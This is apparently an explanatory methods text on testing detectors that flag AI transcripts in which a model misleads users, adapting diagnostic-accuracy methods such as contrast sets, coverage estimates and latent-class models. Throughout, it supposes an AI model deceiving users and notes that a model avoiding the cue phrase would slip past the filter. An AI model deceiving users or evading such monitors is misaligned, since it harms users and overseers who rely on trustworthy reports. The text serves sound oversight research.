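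The engineer should also decide in advance how to count unclear results. An AI judge may output "can't tell", and leaving out those cases removes the difficult ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a conservative rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an unclear result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. When Schuetz and colleagues compared ways of handling unreadable scans of the heart's arteries, this rule gave an accuracy of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the others gave 0.96 to 0.99.

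### Finding cases and writing cases

The engineer needs real transcripts to learn how often misleading ones contain the cue. To learn what the filter responds to, the engineer needs transcripts written for the test, so that they can control where the cue appears.

The safest way to find real cases is to take transcripts at random, or every transcript from a fixed period, and check them all against the log. Less careful sampling can greatly inflate the results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis of 31 meta-analyses, in which studies that didn't enrol patients consecutively overestimated accuracy by 50% compared with those that did. It also cites a review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which studies that recruited known patients and healthy controls separately overestimated performance about threefold, because the patients tended to be very ill and the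 controls very healthy.

Writers who have never seen the phrase list should draft the scenarios for the written cases. They may still guess the cues, as a language model can, so it helps to give them facts instead of a theme. The facts might be a log with three failed tests and a user who asks whether the work is finished. The engineer can then count how many of the misleading drafts contain the phrase. If 85% do, compared with 40% of the real cases, the writers have guessed the cue and their drafts can't replace real transcripts.

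Someone who does know the phrases then turns each scenario into four versions. In this example, a user asks for a sales report and the model rounds the figures:

| | Model misled the user | Model did not mislead the user |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present: "the user won't notice the rounding" | The user wanted exact figures, and the answer calls them exact | The user wanted round figures, and the answer calls them rounded |
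| Cue absent: "round numbers are easier to read" | The user wanted exact figures, and the answer calls them exact | The user wanted round figures, and the answer calls them rounded |

Researchers call a group of cases like this a contrast set, because the cases are nearly identical but have different right answers. Each scenario includes a hard negative and a misleading transcript without the cue. The four versions share a topic and are about the same length, so a detector can't do well by relying on topic or length.

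Röttger and colleagues used contrasts of this kind in HateCheck. "No [group] deserves to die" shares most of its words with a hateful sentence, so a filter that flags it as hateful has probably ignored the "No". The results show which contrasts a filter fails on, but not how many mistakes it would make on a real website.

Misleading transcripts without the cue need as much care as the hard negatives, since a model that had learned to avoid the phrase would produce them. The National Research Council committee made a similar point about airport X-ray machines, whose accuracy might look impressive in trials if nobody had yet tried to disguise a dangerous object. In use, guards can correct false alarms by opening the bags that look suspicious, but nothing corrects the error when a dangerous bag looks harmless.

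### Checking that hard negatives are hard

A harmless case written to resemble a harmful one may not resemble it much. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how often a program that blocks harmful requests to AI models would also block harmless ones. They had a language model write a harmless counterpart, similar in topic and style, to each of 320 harmful requests.

Three of the researchers then rated 100 of the counterparts without seeing one another's ratings or any model's verdict. They judged separately whether answering the request would cause real harm and whether the request looked harmful. For 97 of the requests, no rater expected real harm, and no request was judged harmful by a majority, so the ratings largely confirmed the labels. But the average rating for looking harmful was only 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the counterparts read like ordinary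 requests, so few of them can have been hard negatives.

A single question about harm would have missed this. The raters were checking their own test, but had little reason to make it look easier than it was. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their rates of wrongly blocked requests apply to ordinary traffic, and use other benchmarks for harmless requests that resemble attacks.

Separate ratings of appearance also help when a detector has no phrase list. Nobody knows exactly which cues an AI judge or a linear probe uses, so nobody can count them. Raters can instead score how suspicious each transcript looks, and the engineer can include suspicious-looking transcripts among both the positive and negative examples. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) contains a scale for this purpose. A request scores 1 if its wording makes the harm unmistakable and 5 if it looks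 benign, and the rater must ignore any intent that the wording doesn't show. The scale is only a substitute for knowing the cue, because what looks suspicious to a rater may not be what triggers a probe.

### Holding out sources and labelling blind

Some test cases should come from sources that the engineer didn't use while building the filter. New cases from the same source share its patterns, which is why image detectors that recognised over 97% of new images from the source they were trained on did much worse on images from other generators. For the phrase filter, a source could be an AI model, a type of task or a team of authors. If the engineer compiled the phrase list after reading one model's transcripts, the test should include a model whose transcripts the engineer has never read.

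Labellers should not know whether the filter flagged a case. In *Paved with True Intents*, annotators saw only the raw prompt, without its original label or other people's answers. They therefore couldn't copy an earlier verdict, though they still read the same words a classifier would. For the phrase filter, labellers can work from the user's request, the final answer and the log, without the reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning also hides the phrase itself, which would hardly ever appear in an answer addressed to the user.

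The labellers also shouldn't know which of the four versions an author meant to write. If they can't confirm the intended label from the log, the engineer should drop the whole scenario, because dropping only one version would leave the groups unequal.

A person who operates the detector must not know the right answers either. *Gold Coast criteria for ALS diagnosis* rated one study as having a high risk of bias because the assessors who applied the rules already knew the final diagnosis. This bias can't affect a phrase filter unless an engineer who knows the answers decides by hand whether a borderline flag counts.

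### Four cells of 200

Suppose 200 scenarios produce 200 transcripts for each cell, and the filter flags the following numbers, which are invented:

| | Model misled the user | Model did not mislead the user |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 190 of 200 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Cue absent | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |

The cue phrase raises the filter's firing rate by 93 percentage points, whether or not the model misled the user. When the cue phrase is held fixed, misleading the user makes no difference to the observed rate. With samples of this size, a true difference of about 4 points in either direction is still plausible among transcripts with the phrase, and about 3 points among those without it. Both are far smaller than the phrase's effect, which indicates that the filter tracks the phrase.

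Other detectors would produce different patterns:

| Detector | Misled, cue present | Misled, cue absent | Not misled, cue present | Not misled, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | 95% | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Comparison of the answer with the log | 70% | 70% | 3% | 3% |
| Phrase filter that also checks the context | 95% | 2% | 5% | 2% |

The plain phrase filter and the version that checks the context both score 95% in the first column and 2% in the last, the only two columns a circular test would include. They differ only on hard negatives. Both miss nearly every misleading transcript that lacks the phrase, while the log comparison catches 70% of them.

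The engineer has to report the four cells separately, because the combined results make the phrase filter look useless. It flags 194 of the 400 misleading transcripts and 194 of the 400 others, because the engineer put the phrase into half of each group. In the original worked example, where the phrase was much more common in misleading transcripts, the filter flagged them about six times as often as the others. The four cells also can't show what share of flags would be correct in real use, because the engineer decided how many misleading transcripts to include.

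### Estimating coverage

By fixing the share of cases that contain the cue, the four-cell design departs from the definition of independence on purpose. The real cases supply the missing figure. Suppose the engineer checks a random sample of transcripts against the log until 100 misleading ones turn up, and 40 of them contain the phrase. Coverage is then about 40%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.30 to 0.50. Combining this with the firing rates from the four cells gives the sensitivity:

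Low end: 0.02 + 0.93 × 0.30 = 0.299

Best estimate: 0.02 + 0.93 × 0.40 = 0.392

High end: 0.02 + 0.93 × 0.50 = 0.485

The filter's real sensitivity is therefore between about 0.30 and 0.49. The firing rates are estimates too, but accounting for their uncertainty barely widens the range.

The engineer needs both parts. The four cells would look the same at any coverage, and the coverage estimate doesn't show whether the filter detects the phrase or how it handles honest transcripts that contain the phrase.

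A simpler approach is to run the filter on the 100 real cases and count the flags. It should flag about 39, which gives much the same interval. The count is also a useful check on the written cases. If the filter flagged only 15, the phrase is probably neater in the written cases than in real model output, and the engineer should trust the direct count.

But the direct count doesn't explain the misses. The two-part estimate shows that most of them come from low coverage, so the engineer should look for a different cue instead of refining this one. The two-part estimate is also easier to update. When the company switches to a new AI model, the engineer can measure its coverage and keep the firing rates, as long as the new model's wording of the phrase is similar.

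Honest transcripts from the random sample give the false-alarm rate. If 50 of 1,000 contain the phrase, the interval for that share is 3.8% to 6.5%, and the filter's false-alarm rate is between about 5.5% and 8.1%.

The average can hide large differences between sources. Suppose the 100 misleading transcripts came from four AI models, 25 from each, and the phrase appeared in 18, 12, 7 and 3 of them. The filter's estimated sensitivity would be 69% for the first model and 13% for the last. With only 25 cases each, these estimates are rough, and the phrase's true coverage for the last model could be anywhere from 4% to 30%, but the gap between the two models is too wide to be chance. The overall figure of 39% describes this mix of models and is little help in predicting the filter's sensitivity for a fifth.

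As a benchmark for sample size, Choi and colleagues report that an estimate near 50% from 320 cases is uncertain by 5.4 percentage points in either direction. They do not pool three runs of their program on the same requests, because repeated decisions about the same items are not independent evidence. For the same reason, 200 transcripts written from 20 templates provide less evidence than 200 separate scenarios.

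### What the test costs

Finding 100 misleading transcripts at a prevalence of 1% means checking about 10,000. If each takes six minutes, that is 1,000 hours. The written cases take much less work, but adding more would hardly help. Doubling them from 200 to 400 per cell leaves the range for sensitivity almost unchanged, while doubling the real cases from 100 to 200 narrows it from about ±9 points to about ±6.

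When the target is rare, even careful labellers can distort the estimate. Suppose they find all 100 misleading transcripts but also mislabel 1% of the 9,900 honest ones. The test now has 199 transcripts labelled misleading, and almost half of them are honest. Only 5% of those honest ones contain the phrase, so measured coverage falls from 40% to 23%. Having a second person check every transcript that the first labelled misleading would take about 200 extra labels and remove most of these errors.

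The engineer can also save work by using the filter to choose what to label, as long as the unflagged transcripts have a known chance of selection. In the original worked example, the filter flagged 697 of 10,000 transcripts, 39 of them correctly. The engineer could label all 697 and a random 1,000 of the other 9,303. If 7 of those 1,000 turn out to be misleading, the filter missed about 65 of the 9,303, and its sensitivity is about 39/104, or 37.5%. This selection depends on the detector, but the engineer knows each transcript's chance of being selected and can correct for it. The method takes 1,697 labels instead of 10,000, but the estimate of missed transcripts rests on only seven, so the interval for sensitivity runs from about 23% to 60%.

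The correction isn't possible when the only known cases are ones that an earlier detector found. If a company's old filter searched for similar phrases, it might have been three times as likely to find a misleading transcript with the phrase as one without it. Coverage of 40% would then look like 67%, and the new filter's sensitivity would look like 64% instead of 39%.

The bias can also make the filter look worse than it is. If the company already blocks the answers its filter flags, users never see them and never complain, so a collection of complaints would contain hardly any cases with the phrase. The National Research Council committee described a similar difficulty with polygraph tests for job applicants. An employer that turns away everyone who fails can't find out how those people would have behaved at work. The committee suggested comparing the later conduct of employees hired with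 different scores, but knew of no study that had done so.

If the risk is acceptable, a company can avoid the problem by running a new filter for a while and recording its flags without acting on them. Otherwise the engineer should record how each case was found and report coverage separately for complaints, random checks and older detectors. If the figures differ widely, at least some of these sources are biased.

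### Questions for auditing a published test

Faults of this kind are common even in a field with established checklists. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, a 2026 review of a stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer, used QUADAS-3 to assess 28 estimates of accuracy. The reviewers found a high risk of bias from the choice of participants in 20 estimates, and from the way researchers established the target condition in 16. In recurring faults, researchers set thresholds after seeing the results, used laboratory confirmation for only some patients, or excluded unclear results.

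The background document for *QUADAS-2* advises against adding up the answers to get a quality score. A total would be particularly misleading for circularity, since a single circular step can ruin a test that is otherwise well designed. The document also keeps "unclear" for studies that don't report enough to decide, which is a common result when a company publishes only a percentage. The following questions apply to a test of any detector:

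- How do the testers define the target condition, and does the definition mention anything the detector looks for?
- What evidence settled each label, and did the detector use the same evidence?
- Did the labellers know the detector's result, or see the cue while they were labelling?
- Who wrote or collected the cases, and what did they know about the detector?
- Could a case enter the test only if this detector, or a similar one, had flagged it?
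- Did flagged and unflagged cases get the same check?
- What share of the positive cases contains the cue, and what share of the negative ones?
- How does that share among the positives compare with a sample from real use?
- When did the makers fix the detector and its threshold, and did they change anything after seeing the results?
- Which sources of test cases did the makers avoid while they were building the detector?
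- Do the testers report counts for each group separately, including hard negatives, positives without the cue, unclear results and excluded cases?

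## What can be learned when no independent criterion exists?

The test of the phrase filter relied on a log of what the model had been told. No such log exists for many target conditions, including a model's intention to deceive. The problem is also common in medicine. In a review of methods for estimating error rates, Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined standard. Researchers without an independent criterion have to combine several imperfect answers or settle for a weaker claim.

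### Panels and composite standards

A panel of experts can decide whether the condition is present in each case, but this works poorly if the experts share the detector's weaknesses. For example, a panel that reads whole transcripts may react to "the user won't notice" much as the phrase filter does. Walter and Irwig similarly warn against treating a senior clinician as always right, because this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

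A composite standard replaces the panel with a fixed rule that combines several imperfect tests. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, say that the rule should leave out the detector under evaluation, to avoid incorporation bias. The choice of rule also matters a lot when the condition is rare. Suppose two checks each catch 70% of misleading transcripts and wrongly flag 3% of the others, and that their errors and the phrase filter's are all independent. With 100 misleading transcripts in 10,000, the results would be:

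| Rule for labelling a transcript misleading | Transcripts labelled misleading | Share of those labels that are correct | Phrase filter's measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either check flags it | 676 | 13% | 11% |
| Both checks flag it | 58 | 85% | 34% |

The filter's real sensitivity is 39%, so the stricter rule gives a much closer estimate, even though it misses about half of the misleading transcripts. The estimate would be worse if both checks caught only blatant cases, because the filter might behave differently on subtle ones.

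Umemneku Chikere and colleagues advise against another method, discrepancy analysis, in which researchers compare a detector with an imperfect standard and send only the disagreements to a further test, the resolver. The resolver can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so it can raise the detector's score but not lower it. If the detector agrees with the standard on 800 of 1,000 cases, resolving the other 200 by coin toss would raise its score from 80% to about 90%.

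### The latent-class model

A latent-class model treats nobody's answer as the truth. It assumes that every case belongs to one of two unseen classes, with the condition or without it, and works out the error rates from how often the detectors agree. Let π be the prevalence, s₁ and s₂ the sensitivities of two detectors, and f₁ and f₂ their false-alarm rates. Then

P(both detectors flag a case) = π × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂

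Similar equations give the probabilities of the other three answer patterns. Researchers count how often each pattern occurs and look for the values of π, s and f that best reproduce the counts.

This can work only if the data contain at least as many free frequencies as unknowns. J detectors produce 2^J possible patterns, of which 2^J − 1 have free frequencies, because the frequencies add up to 1. The unknowns are two rates for each detector and one prevalence for each population.

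| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three detectors, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two detectors, two populations | 6 | 6 |

The multiplication in the formula depends on conditional independence. Among cases with the condition, one detector's answer must not help predict another's, and the same must hold among cases without it. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) explains that the model therefore attributes all agreement between detectors to the condition. If two detectors agree more often than chance, the model rates both as accurate.

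### Two tests in two populations

The last row of the table is the design Hui and Walter (1980) proposed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* for comparing a new test with a standard whose error rates are unknown. Besides conditional independence, it requires the two populations to have different prevalences and each test to have the same error rates in both. The equations also have a second solution in which the healthy and diseased groups are swapped, so researchers have to assume that the standard is better than chance.

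Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data came from 555 people in a southern US school district, where the estimated prevalence was 2.7%, and 1,322 at a Missouri sanatorium, where it was 71.7%. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%, close to the estimates.

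That comparison checks only the misses, because all 362 patients had the disease. The false-alarm rates, estimated at 0.7% and 1.6%, are harder to trust. Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests detect an immune reaction in the skin. A healthy person with past exposure to tuberculosis would probably react to both, and the model would classify that person as diseased.

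The assumption of equal error rates is also hard to satisfy. Patients in a sanatorium are likely to be sicker than infected people in a school district, so a spectrum effect could make a test more sensitive in the sanatorium. For the phrase filter, the two populations might be transcripts from two AI models, but the filter's coverage could differ widely between them.

### When the model finds the cue

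Suppose the company runs three phrase filters from different suppliers. All three look for the running example's cue, and each fires on 95% of transcripts that contain it and 2% of those that don't. Their remaining errors are independent. With the shares from the worked example (40% and 5%), the cue appears in 5.35% of all transcripts at 1% prevalence. The latent-class model would give these results:

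| | True value for misleading transcripts | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 5.35% |
| Sensitivity of each filter | 0.392 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate of each filter | 0.0665 | 0.02 |

The estimates describe the cue perfectly. Once you know whether a transcript contains the phrase, the filters' results are independent, so the unseen class, as defined in the model, is transcripts that contain the phrase rather than transcripts that mislead the user. The sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same 0.95 and 0.02 as in the circular test, even though nobody wrote an example or supplied a label. When all three filters flag a transcript, the model's estimated probability of the condition is above 99.9%, but only about 7.5% of such transcripts are misleading.

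Adding a fourth phrase filter would not reveal the mistake. Four detectors give 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, so the model could fit badly. Here it would fit to within sampling noise, because the data do contain two classes.

Replacing one of the three phrase filters with the earlier detector, which compares the answer with the log, doesn't help either. If that detector's errors are unrelated to the cue, the model still fits all three detectors exactly, with the cue as the condition. The log comparison's estimated sensitivity would then be only 8%, instead of its real 70%, because the model counts agreement between the two remaining phrase filters as evidence of what is true.

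Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, state the underlying requirement that all the tests correspond to the same disease state. Given the phrase filter and two sound checks whose answers were related only through the target condition, the model would recover the filter's real rates. But someone has to know that the checks meet these conditions before running the model.

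### Correlated errors in real and simulated data

Pepe and Janes tested the model on data where the truth was available. Three hearing tests had examined 666 subjects, and a separate standard established which of them had impaired hearing. The published figures imply roughly the following estimates:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, from the standard | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
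| Sensitivity, from the model | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate, from the standard | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| False-alarm rate, from the model | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The tests tended to make the same mistakes, so the model greatly overestimated the accuracy of all three. These shared mistakes would also have affected a composite standard. A rule that classified hearing as impaired when at least two tests indicated impairment would have missed 30% of the impaired cases and wrongly included 42% of the unimpaired ones. Data from only three tests cannot show whether the independence assumption holds, so Pepe and Janes needed the outside standard to discover the problem.

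Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four diagnostic tests, of which only tests 1 and 2 had correlated errors among diseased people. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of settings. The latent class model overestimated the sensitivity of the correlated tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and in some cases by about 40. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people per data set, this fell to about 5%, because more data made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the truth.

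With four tests, researchers can check whether each pair agrees as often as the fitted model predicts. One common check flagged the correlated pair, tests 1 and 2, in 12% of data sets and flagged tests 3 and 4, whose errors were unrelated, in 65%. In one setting where all four tests were equally accurate, the correlation raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 from 82% to 87%. The model fitted this extra agreement by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests. Based on those estimates, it predicted that tests 3 and 4 would agree 79% of the time. They actually agreed 82% of the time, so the mismatch appeared in the wrong pair. The check worked when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2.

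Correlated errors can also damage the estimates for a test that doesn't share them. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four related blood tests and one independent test, a laboratory culture. When the blood tests' errors were correlated among infected people and the model ignored this, its 95% interval for the culture's false-alarm rate contained the true value in only 8% of data sets. Treating the culture as infallible was even worse, because the intervals for the blood tests' false-alarm rates then never contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues conclude that a latent-class model with a wrong independence assumption is still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. However, their simulation included an independent test, and none is available for the three phrase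 filters.

### Corrections and their assumptions

The most direct correction adds a term to the model for the extra agreement between a particular pair of tests, but researchers have to know which pair needs it. Sometimes this is clear from how the tests work. In *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, two of the four tests measured the same biological process. Choosing the pair that the model fits poorly is risky, because the usual checks often identify the wrong pair.

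Another correction, called a random effect, lets each test's sensitivity vary from person to person with some unseen characteristic, such as the severity of the disease. A careful choice of tests can't remove the dependence that this characteristic creates between them. A large tumour is presumably easier to find by physical examination, imaging and microscopy, although *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* treats the three as independent because they use different biological principles. Similarly, a blatant lie may be easier to catch from both a model's reasoning and its log. The characteristic is usually assumed to follow a bell curve. Keddie and colleagues also assumed that it affected all four blood tests equally and the culture not at all.

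Keddie and colleagues applied several such models to 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The culture's estimated sensitivity ranged from 60% to 74%, depending on which errors the model allowed to be correlated. The model that allowed for correlation among both infected and uninfected people fitted best, but two models with different assumptions fitted almost as well. They recommend allowing for correlation even when its presence is uncertain, because this usually reduces precision only slightly.

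Extra information about the truth is more useful than a more elaborate model. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Paul Albert and Lori Dodd found that it is nearly impossible to tell competing models of the correlation apart. But when a gold standard was available for even a small percentage of cases, the choice of model hardly affected the estimates. An engineer who can establish the truth for a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts should do that before adding a fourth or fifth detector.

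### Several traits, several methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell whether measurements agree because they measure the same trait or because they use similar methods. They defined reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between very different ways. By this standard, agreement among three phrase filters shows that they are reliable but is little evidence that they are valid.

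Campbell and Fiske also argued that a measure can fail by agreeing too much with measures of something else. They recommended measuring several traits by each of several methods and comparing all the correlations. For example, the engineer could score transcripts for deception and carelessness by two methods, one using phrases in the reasoning and the other using the log. The two deception scores should correlate with each other (convergent validity). They should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a carelessness score, even one from the same method (discriminant validity). If the two phrase-based scores correlated at 0.60 and the two deception scores at only 0.15, the phrase-based scores would mostly reflect the method.

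This comparison could expose a shared cue that a latent-class model would mistake for the condition. But someone still has to judge whether two methods are different enough, and methods that look different may respond to the same cue. The traits can also really be related, since a careless model may have more errors to conceal, and in that case a high correlation between them is not a fault.

Correlations between detectors are also harder to interpret when the condition is rare. If 1% of transcripts were misleading, two of the phrase filters would correlate at 0.67, while a phrase filter and the log comparison would correlate at only about 0.05, although both do better than chance at finding misleading transcripts. If half the transcripts were misleading, the correlation between the phrase filter and the log comparison would be about 0.27. A low correlation between different methods may therefore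 show only that the condition is rare, and even a high one doesn't give a detector's sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

### Bounds on accuracy

The engineer can put bounds on some measures of accuracy without labeling any individual case. The phrase filter flags 697 of 10,000 transcripts. If the engineer has good reason to think that at most 1% of the transcripts are misleading, then at most 100 of the flags, or 14%, can be correct. The false-alarm rate must be between 6.0% and 7.0%, whichever transcripts are misleading. These bounds are narrow because misleading transcripts are rare. The same figures don't limit sensitivity, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

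Disagreements also set a minimum on the number of mistakes. If the phrase filter and the log comparison disagree on 970 of the 10,000 transcripts, one of them is wrong each time. Together they make at least 970 mistakes, so at least one of them makes 485 or more. Perfect agreement would not show how many mistakes either makes, because both could be wrong about the same transcripts.

When a standard is imperfect but its error rates are roughly known, researchers can calculate the detector's accuracy for each plausible pair of rates. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, did this for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Specialists read each recording once with the patient's medical information and once without, and the reading with the information served as the standard. If that standard was perfect, the other reading's false-alarm rate was 36%. If the standard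 identified 90% of abnormal recordings and wrongly flagged 2% of normal ones, the rate was 19%. Both figures allow for disagreement between specialists, and both assume that errors in the two readings are independent. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure, but the range is only as reliable as the error rates and assumptions used to calculate it.

### Later outcomes and staged failures

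A detector's makers can also claim that it predicts a later event, and anyone can check that claim. Al-Rubaie, Askie and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, tested a formula for predicting early-onset pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Its developers had reported an AUROC of 0.83. In 4,510 women from three other studies, it was 0.55, close to guessing. Only 25 of the women developed the condition, but even the top of the 95% interval, 0.68, was well below 0.83. The researchers used only women in the trials' control groups, because treatment might have prevented the condition.

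For the phrase filter, the later event might be a user's complaint or a correction to the model's work within a month. If flagged transcripts are followed by more corrections than unflagged ones, the filter is useful for finding work that needs correcting. This doesn't show that it finds deception, because honest mistakes need correcting too and a successful deception may never be discovered.

Besides ruling out weak detectors, staged examples can test whether several detectors agree for the right reason. The engineer could run all three phrase filters on the misleading transcripts from the four-cell test. If each filter flags about 95% of the transcripts with the phrase and 2% of those without it, the filters probably agree on real transcripts because of the phrase. A latent-class estimate based on that agreement should then not count as evidence that they detect deception.
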